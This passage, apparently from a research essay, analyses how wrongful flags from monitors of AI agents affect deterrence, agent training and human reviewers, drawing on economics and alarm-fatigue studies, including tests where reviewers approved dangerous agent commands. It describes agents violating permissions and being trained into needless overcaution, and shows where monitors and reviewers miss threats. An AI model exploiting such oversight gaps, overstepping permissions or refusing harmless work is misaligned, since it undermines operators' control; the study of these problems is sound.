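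For AI agents, most wrongful flags are mistakes about the act, because a misread command, a benign trigger and a disputed rule all involve something the agent did. A monitor that scores every action examines compliant agents as often as violators, so Lando and Mungan's point gives little reassurance and Png's condition applies. Their point does apply when an operator opens the logs only after a file has disappeared. Mistakes about identity can happen when several agents share an account and one agent's deletion is recorded against another. Lando's reason for expecting most side effects of such mistakes to be small, that many people share the risk, doesn't hold when there are only three suspects.

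One of those side effects could be large for agents even without mistaken identity. Lando noted that a second penalty may hurt less than the first, so people who expect to be punished anyway have less to lose by offending. Suppose the monitor in the example ends a session at the first flag, and losing the session is equally bad for the agent whenever it happens. If flags are independent, 55 percent of sessions with 200 harmless actions will end this way. Replacing one of those actions with a violation raises the figure to 92 percent, so the violation adds 37 points of risk, compared with 83 if the monitor never flagged harmless actions. In a session of 1,000 actions it adds only 1.5 points, because a compliant agent would almost certainly lose the session too.

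*Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* (Mungan, 2017) notes that economists disagree about how wrongful convictions affect deterrence, and adds an effect that both sides had left out. When wrongful convictions are common, a criminal record is weaker evidence about the person who has it. The record should then carry less stigma, so people have less reason to avoid getting one. Similarly, a company that sells agents would have less reason to worry about how often its agents are flagged if customers knew that most of the flags were wrong.

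### Keeping a distance from the line

Most people can choose how carefully to comply, not just whether to comply. Schwartz explains that legal error can therefore produce too much care instead of too little.

Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h, the fine is $100, and each km/h of speed is worth $2 to the driver. A speed camera's reading is equally likely to be off by any amount up to 5 km/h in either direction. A driver at exactly 50 then has a 50% chance of a fine. Slowing down by 1 km/h reduces that chance by 10 percentage points, which saves $10 on average and costs $2. The driver therefore has reason to slow down to 45, where the risk disappears. If the camera can instead be off by up to 50 km/h in either direction, slowing down by 1 km/h reduces the chance of a fine by only one percentage point. That saves $1 on average and costs $2, so the driver has reason to speed up.

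Moderate errors in imposing penalties make people overcautious, while very large ones remove the reason for care because behaviour hardly affects the penalty. According to Lando, the economists who analysed both cases thought overcaution was more likely. For an agent, extra care might mean moving a folder to the trash instead of deleting it, or asking permission for something the user has plainly requested.

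An operator gives an agent less reason to be overcautious by matching the penalty to the harm done by falling short of the standard than by setting a fixed penalty for falling short. Schwartz retells an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan about a fence around a cricket ground. The best height is 10 feet, counting both the cost of building and the injuries, but every court wrongly demands 11. If the owner of a 10-foot fence has to pay for all injuries, building the extra foot is attractive because it removes the whole bill. If the owner pays only for injuries that an 11-foot fence would have prevented, the extra foot costs more than it saves, so the owner builds the 10-foot fence despite the courts' mistake.

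### Giving up harmless work

Sometimes the only way to avoid wrongful flags is to give up the activity. Suppose a harmless act is worth *v* to the person who does it, while skipping it is worth nothing and never leads to a penalty. Doing it is worth *v* − *ps* on average, so the person has reason to drop it when

*v* < *ps*

An agent has reason to over-avoid when a harmless act is worth less than the penalty multiplied by *p*, the chance that this particular act will be wrongly penalized. With a $50 penalty and a 10 percent chance, the agent has reason to skip any harmless act worth less than $5. The chance for a particular act can be far above the monitor's average. At an average of 0.4 percent, the agent has reason to skip only acts worth less than 20 cents. But if the monitor flags 60 percent of temporary folder deletions, the agent has reason to skip any such deletion worth less than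 $30.

Raising the penalty discourages more harmless acts. Doubling the fine in Garoupa and Rizzolli's example to $100 would deter violations worth up to $40 instead of $20, but it would also discourage harmless acts worth up to $10 instead of $5. Lowering *p* would deter more violations while discouraging fewer harmless acts.

In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, Kaplow uses the trade-off between deterring harmful conduct and discouraging harmless conduct to ask how much evidence a court should require before it imposes a penalty. Kaplow's examples of discouraged harmless conduct include shops that avoid promotional prices for fear of competition law, and doctors who turn away high-risk patients for fear of malpractice claims.

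If deterrence were all that mattered, the court should choose the standard of evidence that maximises *q* − *p*, the chance of penalising a violator minus the chance of penalising an innocent person. It should accept weaker evidence as long as doing so raises *q* by more percentage points than *p*. This test can work very differently from one based on the cost of review, as the detector that Naagarajan and Streif tested illustrates. Its flag rate was 53.2 points higher for failures than for good runs at the looser threshold, and 52.6 points higher at the stricter one. If those flags carried penalties, the looser threshold would deter very slightly more, even though it flagged twice as many good runs.

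Once people can also give up harmless acts, accepting slightly weaker evidence is worthwhile only if

violations deterred × (harm − benefit to the violator) > harmless acts given up × value of each

Suppose accepting weaker evidence raises *q*, the chance that a violation is penalized, from 50 to 60 percent and *p*, the chance that a harmless act is penalized, from 10 to 12 percent. The penalty is $50. In this version of Kaplow's model, the alternative to a violation is doing nothing, which carries no penalty, so the change deters violations worth between $25 and $30 to the violator. It also deters harmless acts worth between $5 and $6. If it prevents 10 violations that would each do $100 of harm, society gains about $725. That gain exceeds the loss from deterring 100 harmless acts worth about $5.50 each, but not the loss from deterring 1,000. Since harmless actions vastly outnumber violations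 in most agents' work, even a small rise in *p* can cancel the benefit of better deterrence.

Courts often ask whether the person is more likely than not to have committed the violation. For a monitor, that would mean penalising a flagged agent only if the chance that the flag is right exceeds 50 percent. Kaplow shows that such a rule gives the best result only by chance, because it ignores how much harm the violation does and how valuable the discouraged acts are. Raising the threshold to 75 or 95 percent doesn't fix this. Kaplow also finds that checking more often discourages harmless conduct less than accepting weaker evidence does, but costs more.

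A falling number of wrongful penalties can also be misleading. Kaplow points out that requiring stronger evidence can bring more innocent people before the court, because they return to activities they had given up. Similarly, wrongful flags on deletions may fall because the monitor has improved or because the agent has stopped deleting things, and an operator should check which.

### When training adjusts the agent

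An agent can come to avoid flags without weighing costs and benefits or even knowing that a penalty exists. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and training makes the actions with higher rewards more likely. If an action earns a task reward *r*, the monitor flags it with probability *f*, and each flag subtracts *s*, its average reward is

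*r* − *fs*

This formula has no term for whether the action was a violation. Training therefore lowers the probability of a flag, and it lowers the probability of a violation only to the extent that flags and violations are correlated.

Now suppose the monitor adds wrongful flags at the same rate *e* to every option, including doing nothing, and the penalties add up. Every option's average reward falls by *es*, so the differences between options stay the same and the best option doesn't change. As in Lando's argument about mistaken identity, a risk that is the same for every choice gives no reason to prefer one over another.

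The remaining effect of the extra flags is noise in the reward. If they come 10 percent of the time and each subtracts 20 points, the noise has a standard deviation of 6 points. If the test is a gap of two standard errors, telling apart two actions whose average rewards differ by 10 points would take about 3 tries of each. If the averages differ by 1 point, it would take nearly 300. An unlucky start can also have a lasting effect, because once training has made an action rare, there may be little new evidence to correct the mistake.

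If every action is equally likely to be wrongly flagged, an agent that takes more steps to finish a task can expect to lose more points. With a 10 percent chance of a wrongful flag at each step and a 20-point penalty per flag, an agent that takes 20 steps loses 40 points on average, and one that takes 2 steps loses 4. If the extra steps include checking what a folder contains before deleting it, training would discourage those checks.

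More serious trouble comes from flags tied to some feature of harmless work. Suppose a coding agent has to free up disk space and can do one of three things. It can delete the temporary folder, which is harmless and earns 10 points. It can delete a cache that other people use, without permission, which is a violation but frees more space and earns 12. Or it can do nothing and earn 0. A flag costs 20 points, and the monitor catches the violation 90 percent of the time. The table gives the average reward for each action if the monitor makes no wrongful flags, if it adds 10 percentage points to the flag rate of every action, and if it wrongly flags 60 percent of deletions of the temporary folder:

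| Action | No wrongful flags | 10 points more on every action | 60% of harmless deletions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the temporary folder | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Delete the shared cache | −6 | −8 | −6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −2 | 0 |

When flags are spread evenly, the harmless deletion still scores 10 points more than doing nothing. If the flags fall on harmless deletions instead, doing nothing becomes the best choice once the monitor flags more than half of those deletions, because 10 is then less than *p* × 20. This happens even though the monitor catches violations as well as before. The same condition, *v* < *ps*, applied to people who weigh costs and benefits.

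The operator might try a smaller penalty. If the monitor flags 60 percent of harmless deletions, any penalty between about 7 and 17 points makes deleting the temporary folder the best choice. But if it flags 80 percent of them, no penalty will work, because the violation has the highest average reward below about 13 points and doing nothing has the highest above that. The operator then has to improve the monitor or give the agent another way to do the job. If moving the folder to the trash earned 8 points and was flagged 5 percent of the time, its average reward at a 20-point penalty would be 7, and training would favour it over doing nothing.

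These calculations apply only when flags affect the reward. They also treat each action separately, so they can't predict whether a language model trained to avoid one kind of deletion would become reluctant to delete anything.

### Repeated dealings when signals are unreliable

An operator can also penalise an agent by ending or suspending the relationship. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, a 1984 paper by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, studies a similar problem. Firms in a cartel agree to produce less so that prices stay high. No firm can see how much the others produce, and a low price may mean either that someone cheated or that demand was weak. In the model, whenever the price drops below a set level, the firms compete for a fixed number of periods and then cooperate again. This threat deters all cheating, so every price war follows a fall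 in demand. The firms punish one another even though they know that nobody broke the agreement, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

The same reasoning applies to a company that hires a contractor month after month. Suppose each month of work is worth 1 to the contractor, who values every later month at a fraction *δ* of the month before. A flag leads to a suspension of *T* months. If the contractor always complies, the relationship is worth

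*V* = 1 / (1 − *δ*(1 − *p*) − *pδ*<sup>*T*+1</sup>)

A suspension costs the contractor *δ*(1 − *δ*<sup>*T*</sup>)*V*, which takes the place of *s* in the deterrence condition. A violation that brings a one-off gain *g* therefore doesn't pay if

*g* < (*q* − *p*) × *δ*(1 − *δ*<sup>*T*</sup>)*V*

Let *δ* be 0.95, and let the monitor flag 55 percent of months with a violation and 5 percent of months without one. If the company never suspended the contractor and the contractor complied anyway, the relationship would be worth 20. If the company ends the relationship permanently at the first flag, it lasts 20 months on average even when the contractor does nothing wrong, and its value drops to 10.3. A five-month suspension keeps the value at 16.5 and still deters violations worth up to about 1.8. If the most tempting violation is worth 1.6, five months is the best choice, because a four-month suspension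 would deter violations only up to 1.5 and a longer one would reduce the relationship's value unnecessarily.

Leniency therefore works better when the temptation to violate is small compared with the value of continuing the relationship. When violations are worth 4, the suspension has to last two years, and the relationship is worth only 12. When violations are worth more than about 4.9, even ending the relationship permanently doesn't deter them.

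Better evidence allows more leniency. If a reviewer cleared four in five wrongful flags before they led to a suspension, and never cleared a correct one, a four-month suspension would be enough to deter violations worth 1.6, and the value would rise to 19.3. Rules that suspend an agent only after several flags can also prevent wrongful suspensions, but they do little to deter a single serious violation.

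In Green and Porter's cartel, the threat of punishment deters all cheating, so any punishment falls on firms that did not cheat. An operator who likewise saw only wrongful flags might conclude that the penalties were pointless and remove them, which would make violations worthwhile. But this argument for keeping penalties applies only if the agent responds to the threat. A deployed model that no longer learns and has no information about the suspension rule will commit just as many violations per action with the rule as without it. Suspending such a model is worthwhile only if the harm prevented exceeds the value of the work lost.

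## Experiments on people who answer alarms

Axelsson predicted that people would stop answering alarms that are mostly false. Psychologists have tested this with alarms outside computer security, looking for a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less often or more slowly to a warning system that has raised false alarms before. Most of these experiments gave students short, artificial tasks.

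### Threats of electric shock

Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, studied people who were waiting for an electric shock. They received three successive warnings over three minutes and could act to protect themselves at any time before the shock was due. A false alarm was a threatened shock that never came. Breznitz found that false alarms affected both people's fear and their protective behaviour when the next threat came. In other experiments, Breznitz varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and in one tried to restore the system's credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms.

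Breznitz noticed that most of the people who protected themselves did so as soon as Warning A began, although they could have waited for B and C. If reviewers of AI agents behave similarly, they decide whether to take a flag seriously when it first appears, before opening the log that would show whether it is correct. The monitor's reputation would then affect their decision more than the evidence in the case. But Breznitz's participants expected pain, and part of what changed was their fear. A reviewer who gets a flag about somebody else's files has much less to fear, so the size of Breznitz's effects is a poor guide to the size of the effects in an office.

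### Answering alarms as often as they are true

*Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) studied the question in a setting closer to ordinary work. The researchers interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms taken from civilian aircraft cockpits. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. The alarms had three levels of urgency, marked by green, yellow and red lights and matching sounds.

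About 90 percent of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other 10 percent or so answered either all of the alarms or none of them.

Probability matching is a poor strategy if every alarm is alike. Suppose 75 percent of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Answering every alarm is right 75 percent of the time. Answering a random 75 percent of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time, because the ignored alarms are as likely to be true as the answered ones. If only 25 percent of alarms are true, answering none is right 75 percent of the time, and answering a random 25 percent is again right 62.5 percent of the time. Under the reviewer's cost-benefit rule, identical flags should also be either all answered or all ignored, so on this point the minority behaved more sensibly than the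 majority.

The alarms differed slightly, though, and answering one interferes more with the main task when that task is difficult. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the article, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task both had small but significant effects on response rates. Some of the participants' selectivity may therefore have been good judgement. But it would be a coincidence if good judgement produced response rates that matched the alarms' reliability so closely.

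If people reviewing an AI agent's actions also matched, they could miss nearly all the violations when a monitor's precision is very low. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 actions, 2 percent of the 4,083 flags were right. A reviewer who matched would open about 2 percent of the flags, or 82, and find one or two of the 83 flagged violations. This is not a forecast, since Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms that were true less than 25 percent of the time. In later laboratory experiments, most participants left many alarms unanswered when half or fewer were true, but this was much less common when they could look up whether an alarm was valid. A reviewer with a readable log and time to read it can check flags in a similar way.

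### Compliance and reliance

A monitor influences people even when it raises no flags, because they take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer therefore distinguished compliance from reliance. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert.

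Compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on how often unflagged actions are free of violations. In the example above, the monitor missed 17 violations among about 996,000 unflagged actions, or about one in 59,000. If it raised ten times as many wrongful flags, the rate would be about one in 56,000. A reviewer with perfect judgement would then trust flags less but trust silence as much as before.

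*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) tested whether people do this. The researchers paid 32 students at the University of Illinois to do two tasks at once. Each student used one hand on a joystick to keep a drifting target in place, while also watching a gauge and pressing a key if its value left a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the range changed every 30 seconds, so checking it took real mental effort.

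After practice, each student did 80 trials, and the gauge went out of range in 40 of them. One group had no help, and the other three had a recorded voice as an alarm. For one of these three groups, the alarm was always right. For another, it caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. For the third, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

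| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Skill at telling failures from normal readings (*d′*) | Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect alarm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Alarm with false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| Alarm with misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.37 |

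(A higher *d′* means that people separate failures from normal readings better, whether they lean towards reporting or towards staying quiet.)

The students with false alarms did worse than the students with no alarm, even though their alarm never missed a failure. The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was a slower response. The students still reported 93 percent of the failures the alarm announced, but they took about four times as long as the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were checking the gauge first.

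Even after checking, the students were also misled by some false alarms. They reported a failure 35 percent of the time when the alarm sounded falsely, compared with 8 percent when it stayed silent on a normal trial. Dixon and colleagues stress that students rejected most of the false alarms. For an agent that has done nothing wrong, the 35 percent is more worrying, because it is the share of false alarms that a person checked and then confirmed. The gauge was hard to read and the students were in a hurry, but people reviewing a long agent log face similar conditions.

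The false alarms also affected reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured how well students kept the joystick target in place before anything had happened in a trial. Students with the false-alarm system had an average error of 243, against 182 for the group whose alarm missed failures and between about 100 and 130 for the other two groups. They were evidently watching the gauge even though their alarm's silence always meant that nothing had failed.

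Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. First, frequent alarms may be disruptive whatever they mean, and students who got false alarms heard 72 alarms in 80 trials. Second, false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may decide that the whole system is bad. Third, students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm, which would be fairly sensible since alarms were so frequent and the range took effort to work out. Dixon and colleagues doubt the third explanation because the students' decisions were slower, although they might have been slower still without preparing.

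The evidence that false alarms do more harm than misses is strongest for the gauge, where the false-alarm group was clearly slower and less accurate than the group with misses. The difference in joystick error between those two groups could have been chance, with only eight students in each group and one dropped from the analysis. The result also depends on people being able to make up for the misses. The students in the group with misses watched the gauge themselves and caught 95 percent of the failures their alarm missed. A reviewer can't watch every action of an agent that takes thousands, so a violation that the monitor misses is much more likely to stay missed.

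Other experiments found different side effects. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots complied less as alerts became more prone to false alarms, but their performance on the other task improved, perhaps because they stopped spending time on the alerts. Some researchers have also found that misses slightly reduce compliance, but Dixon and colleagues did not.

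The perceived risk of a situation may determine whether false alarms make people check more or less. Wiczorek and Meyer varied both this risk and the type of error the system made. When the risk was high, people whose system was prone to false alarms checked more often, both after alarms and when there was no alarm. People whose system was prone to misses checked mainly when there was no alarm. More checking is only partly good for a company, because a monitor saves no time if the reviewer rechecks everything.

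### Rare targets without any alarm

People also overlook things that are rare, even if no alarm has ever misled them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. They tended to give up sooner when they seldom found anything.

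The difficulty of finding rare targets is a rival explanation for much of what people call alarm fatigue. If a monitor sends a reviewer 100 flags and one is right, the reviewer has received 99 false alarms and has also searched 100 cases for one target. The monitor's precision is the same number as the share of reviewed cases that are real targets, so a study that only compares a precise monitor with an imprecise one can't separate the effect of mistrust from the effect of rarity.

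The two explanations suggest different remedies. If reviewers have lost faith in the monitor, it may help to explain its past mistakes, as Breznitz tried to do, or to show reviewers evidence that a new version is better. Neither would help much if the problem is that violations rarely turn up. In that case, an operator could plant harmless test violations to make them more common. Raising the monitor's precision should help in both cases.

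The rarity of failures doesn't explain every laboratory result, however. Failures were equally common for all of Dixon's groups, so something else must have made the false-alarm group slower to respond to true alarms.

### Air traffic controllers who did not ignore their alerts

The best-known counterexample comes from working air traffic controllers in the United States, whose software sounds a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed radar and alert data around 495 of these alerts. They found that 45 percent were false, with the share ranging from 28 to 58 percent between centres. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers five facilities and 497 alerts, of which 47 percent were false.

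Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that these controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them later. If controllers had matched their response rate to the reliability of the alerts, as Bliss's students did, they would have ignored about a quarter of true alerts at the centre with the most reliable alerts and more than half at the centre with the least reliable.

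The most likely reason is that the controllers didn't need the alert to find out about a conflict. They were already watching the same aircraft on radar, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could usually see when an alert was false. But when conflicts were hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system and complied with it less. That fits the explanation, because their own view of the traffic helped least in those cases.

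Earlier American research had made controllers look less attentive. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a 2007 government report, found that controllers didn't respond to most alerts, but many of them were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings for aircraft between airports were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded. This is a reasonable way to find unnecessary alerts, but it can't show whether controllers ignored alerts they should have answered, because it treats a lack of response as evidence that an alert was a nuisance.

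An alert that is almost always false may do limited harm if people have other ways to anticipate danger. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in West African airspace, 313 of which experts judged false. Controllers used other, accurate alerts to anticipate conflicts, such as one for aircraft that leave their planned route. The paper warns that this protection could fail if the false alerts sound the same as the useful ones, because people might then disregard them all.

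False-alert rates in the American study were not randomly assigned, so centres with more false alerts may also have different traffic or staff. The study covered only five facilities, and none had a share of false alerts near 98 percent. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that experienced people who follow the work themselves will behave like the students. A programmer who has read each of an agent's steps is in roughly the controller's position, while one who returns from another task to find an approval prompt is closer to Dixon's students and has probably done less checking.

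### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In the largest test of people who oversee an AI agent, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

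Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. Anthropic's automatic monitor, which was about to replace most approval prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused.

Judging by these counts, tired or hurried reviewers would also add little as a second line of defence. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 11 percent of the commands still got past the automatic monitor. Testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands, about 5 percent. If every command had needed approval from both the monitor and a tester, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

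The monitor's rate stayed flat through a session, while the testers' refusals fell from about 17 percent to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. But even early on, testers approved about five dangerous commands in six. If all of them had stayed as alert as they were at the start, the overall refusal rate would have been about 17 percent instead of 13.6. The accumulation of prompts therefore doesn't explain most of the approvals.

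Longer sessions could also explain part of the fall in refusals, since Anthropic did not randomly vary the rate of needless prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. Someone who approves everything without reading gets through 50 prompts faster than someone who reads each one. If such testers made up a larger share of the late cases, refusals would fall even if nobody's attention had changed.

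The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been destroyed. That may have made them careless, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic's study can't show which influence was stronger.

An approval prompt, unlike a flag, doesn't indicate that anything is wrong, so a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands hasn't seen a monitor make 50 mistakes. The study is good evidence that people approve routine requests without much thought, but weaker evidence about how people respond after 50 false flags. Those people might trust the monitor less, though they might also read a flag more carefully than a routine request.

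Anthropic was changing its product in line with the result, so it had more reason to publish a study that favoured the change than one that didn't. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which helps a little. Ordinary bias in the design would also be unlikely to reverse a gap as wide as the one between 13.6 and 89 percent, but the exact figures may not hold for other people and other commands.

### A game with many more threats

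A browser game gives some idea of how well people review commands when dangerous ones are common. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66 percent of them. Players caught 88 percent of the obviously destructive commands.

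The rare-target explanation would predict the contrast with 13.6 percent. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the game's players knew they were looking for threats, lost points for mistakes and had chosen to play. The game's author also warns that the game is not an academic study. The miss rate rose towards the end of runs, but fatigue may not be the cause, because players were running out of time.

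The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. 45 percent of the time, they blocked a harmless command to delete a project's build output, which is much like the temporary folder in the first example of the tidying agent. Only 21 percent of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. When reviewers expect danger, some wrongful refusals come from them rather than from the monitor. Players also tended to block commands that looked dangerous and approve ones that looked familiar. They approved the innocently named `npm run analyze` 65 percent of the time, although the log just above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside server.

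### The experiment that is still missing

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied an AI monitor's false-alarm rate and measured how people's responses changed. Turan's results on reviewer fatigue come from a simulation. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, that signs in a team's working environment can predict when its members will review AI alerts less well.

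The closest design is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which covered their inbox, a trip to the airport and travel plans. One group had to allow or deny every action, another was asked only when the assistant was unsure, and a third set standing rules beforehand. The groups saw the same actions but received different numbers of prompts. They also differed in who made the decisions and how much people had thought about their rules in advance, and any of these differences could affect how well people were protected.

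*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) varies the agent's mistakes, so it leaves open how the monitor's mistakes affect oversight. The researchers recruited 44 people to work with a coding agent, using smart glasses to record where they looked and a watch to record possible physical signs of stress. They wanted to know how oversight changes over repeated tasks and whether a visible failure makes people look more closely again.

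A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to receive few or many wrongful flags, while keeping session length and the number of real violations the same. Another group could review the same cases without flags, to separate mistrust of the monitor from the difficulty of finding rare targets. If the effect were as large as the fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's test, about 100 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level.

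## Experiments on people and models that are wrongly penalised

In theory, wrongful penalties weaken the reason to comply, because people who keep the rules may be punished anyway. Economists have tested this with students playing games for real money. Some experiments measure how the students respond to the risk of a wrongful penalty, and others measure what they do after receiving one.

### Stealing when honest people can be fined

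Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, gave 192 students at the University of Milan–Bicocca a chance to steal. Each student started with a sum, usually €10, and could take another €10 from an anonymous partner. A thief kept the stolen money but paid a €10 fine if caught. The students knew in advance how often thieves would escape the checks and how often honest students would be fined.

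In the first study, with 48 students, 29 percent stole even when the checks made no mistakes and theft brought no profit. The share rose to 81 percent when half of all thieves escaped the fine, and to about 87 percent when every thief was fined but half of the honest students were fined too.

Part of this jump comes from the experiment's design. The fine equalled the amount stolen, so any error made stealing profitable. With a fine of €30, honesty would have remained the better choice at the same error rates, and fewer students might have stolen.

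The second study tested whether wrongful fines do more damage than missed thefts. Another 144 students each made a single decision under one of four sets of rules. On average, stealing was worth €5 more than honesty in all four:

| Starting money | Mistake | Honest student ends with | Thief ends with | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | Half of thieves escape | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75% |
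| €10 | Half of honest students fined | €0 or €10 | €10 | 92% |
| €0 | Half of thieves escape | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94% |
| €20 | Half of honest students fined | €10 or €20 | €20 | 78% |

Among students who started with €10, wrongful fines led to more theft than missed thefts did. But a wrongful fine could also leave these students with nothing, which might itself have led them to steal. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this by changing how much money students started with. Students who began with nothing stole just as readily when the only possible mistake was letting a thief escape, and students who began with €20 stole much less even though they could be wrongly fined. The amount of money at stake therefore explained the difference, and the type of mistake had no detectable effect of its own.

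The students showed no sign of resenting wrongful fines, but they had little opportunity to, because they learned the outcomes only at the end and made no decisions after being wrongly fined. The experiment shows how people respond to a known risk, and a 50 percent risk is far higher than most monitors would impose. It also suggests that a wrongful penalty affects behaviour most when it takes nearly everything a person has. For example, a contractor with only one customer has more to fear from a wrongful dismissal than one with twenty.

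### Punishing people on unreliable information

Researchers have used public-goods games to study what people do after a wrongful penalty. In these games, each member of a group decides how much to give to a shared pot. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) reports such a game with 192 people at the University of Bonn. They played in groups of four for ten rounds, and each person received 20 tokens per round. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group as a whole gained from every contribution, but the giver got back less than half of it.

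After each round, players saw a figure for how much each of the others had given. Depending on the condition, this figure was correct all of the time, 90 percent of the time or half of the time. When it was wrong, it was a random number, which could make a generous player look selfish or a selfish one look generous. In most conditions, players could then pay to punish one another. Each punishment point cost the punisher one token and the target three.

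Grechenig and colleagues found that players punished on 25 percent of occasions when half the figures were random, compared with 13 percent when the figures were always right. The researchers had expected people to punish less when they had less reason to trust the figures. Punishments were slightly milder when half the figures were random, averaging 1.8 points instead of 2.2. The condition with 90 percent accuracy fell in between, though its differences from the other two could have been chance.

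The players in Bonn acted more often on figures they knew to be unreliable. This is almost the reverse of the cry-wolf effect seen in Bliss's students, who ignored many alarms they knew to be unreliable. One reason is that random figures made more people look selfish. Once the researchers adjusted for how much each target appeared to have given, the overall difference between conditions mostly disappeared. In a more detailed analysis, players with poor information also punished small shortfalls more.

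Players who had given less than the group average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens for each punishment point they received, while players who had given at least the average cut theirs by about 0.5 tokens per point. These reactions didn't differ detectably between the accurate and inaccurate conditions, so knowing that the information was poor did not make people react less strongly to undeserved punishment.

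Unreliable information also discouraged the more generous players. When half the figures were random, their contributions fell by about 1.4 tokens more from one round to the next than when all the figures were accurate, even after the analysis accounted for the punishment they had received.

Some of these punishments were deliberate, because some players in such games choose to punish generous people, perhaps out of spite. The target couldn't tell these punishments from mistakes, so the estimate of 0.5 tokens combines reactions to both.

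The next table shows how the groups did overall. The last two columns give the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the groups achieved, after subtracting the cost of punishment. The bottom row comes from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

| Figures correct | Punishment allowed | Average contribution (out of 20) | Gain, rounds 1–5 | Gain, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
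| Always | Yes | 16.8 | 42% | 69% |
| 90% of the time | Yes | 16.4 | 48% | 44% |
| 50% of the time | Yes | 11.3 | 12% | 8% |
| 50% of the time | No | 8.8 | 54% | 34% |
| Always | No | 9.2 | 55% | 37% |

When half the figures were random, the groups were clearly worse off with the power to punish than without it, although any group could have chosen not to use it. When 10 percent were random, contributions stayed almost as high as with perfect information, but in the later rounds the groups kept 44 percent of the possible gain instead of 69 percent, a difference that is only suggestive statistically (*p* = 0.07). An observer who measured only contributions would have seen no problem.

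### When only the innocent are misreported

In the Bonn experiment, errors could hurt contributors or protect free-riders. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) used only errors that hurt contributors, which makes it closer to the problem of wrongful flags. At the University of New South Wales, 339 students played in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a student gave either all 20 tokens or none, and a public record then showed who had given. In the noisy conditions, 10 percent of contributions appeared as "no contribution", while real failures to contribute always appeared correctly. This is equivalent to a monitor that has a 10 percent false-positive rate and misses no violations.

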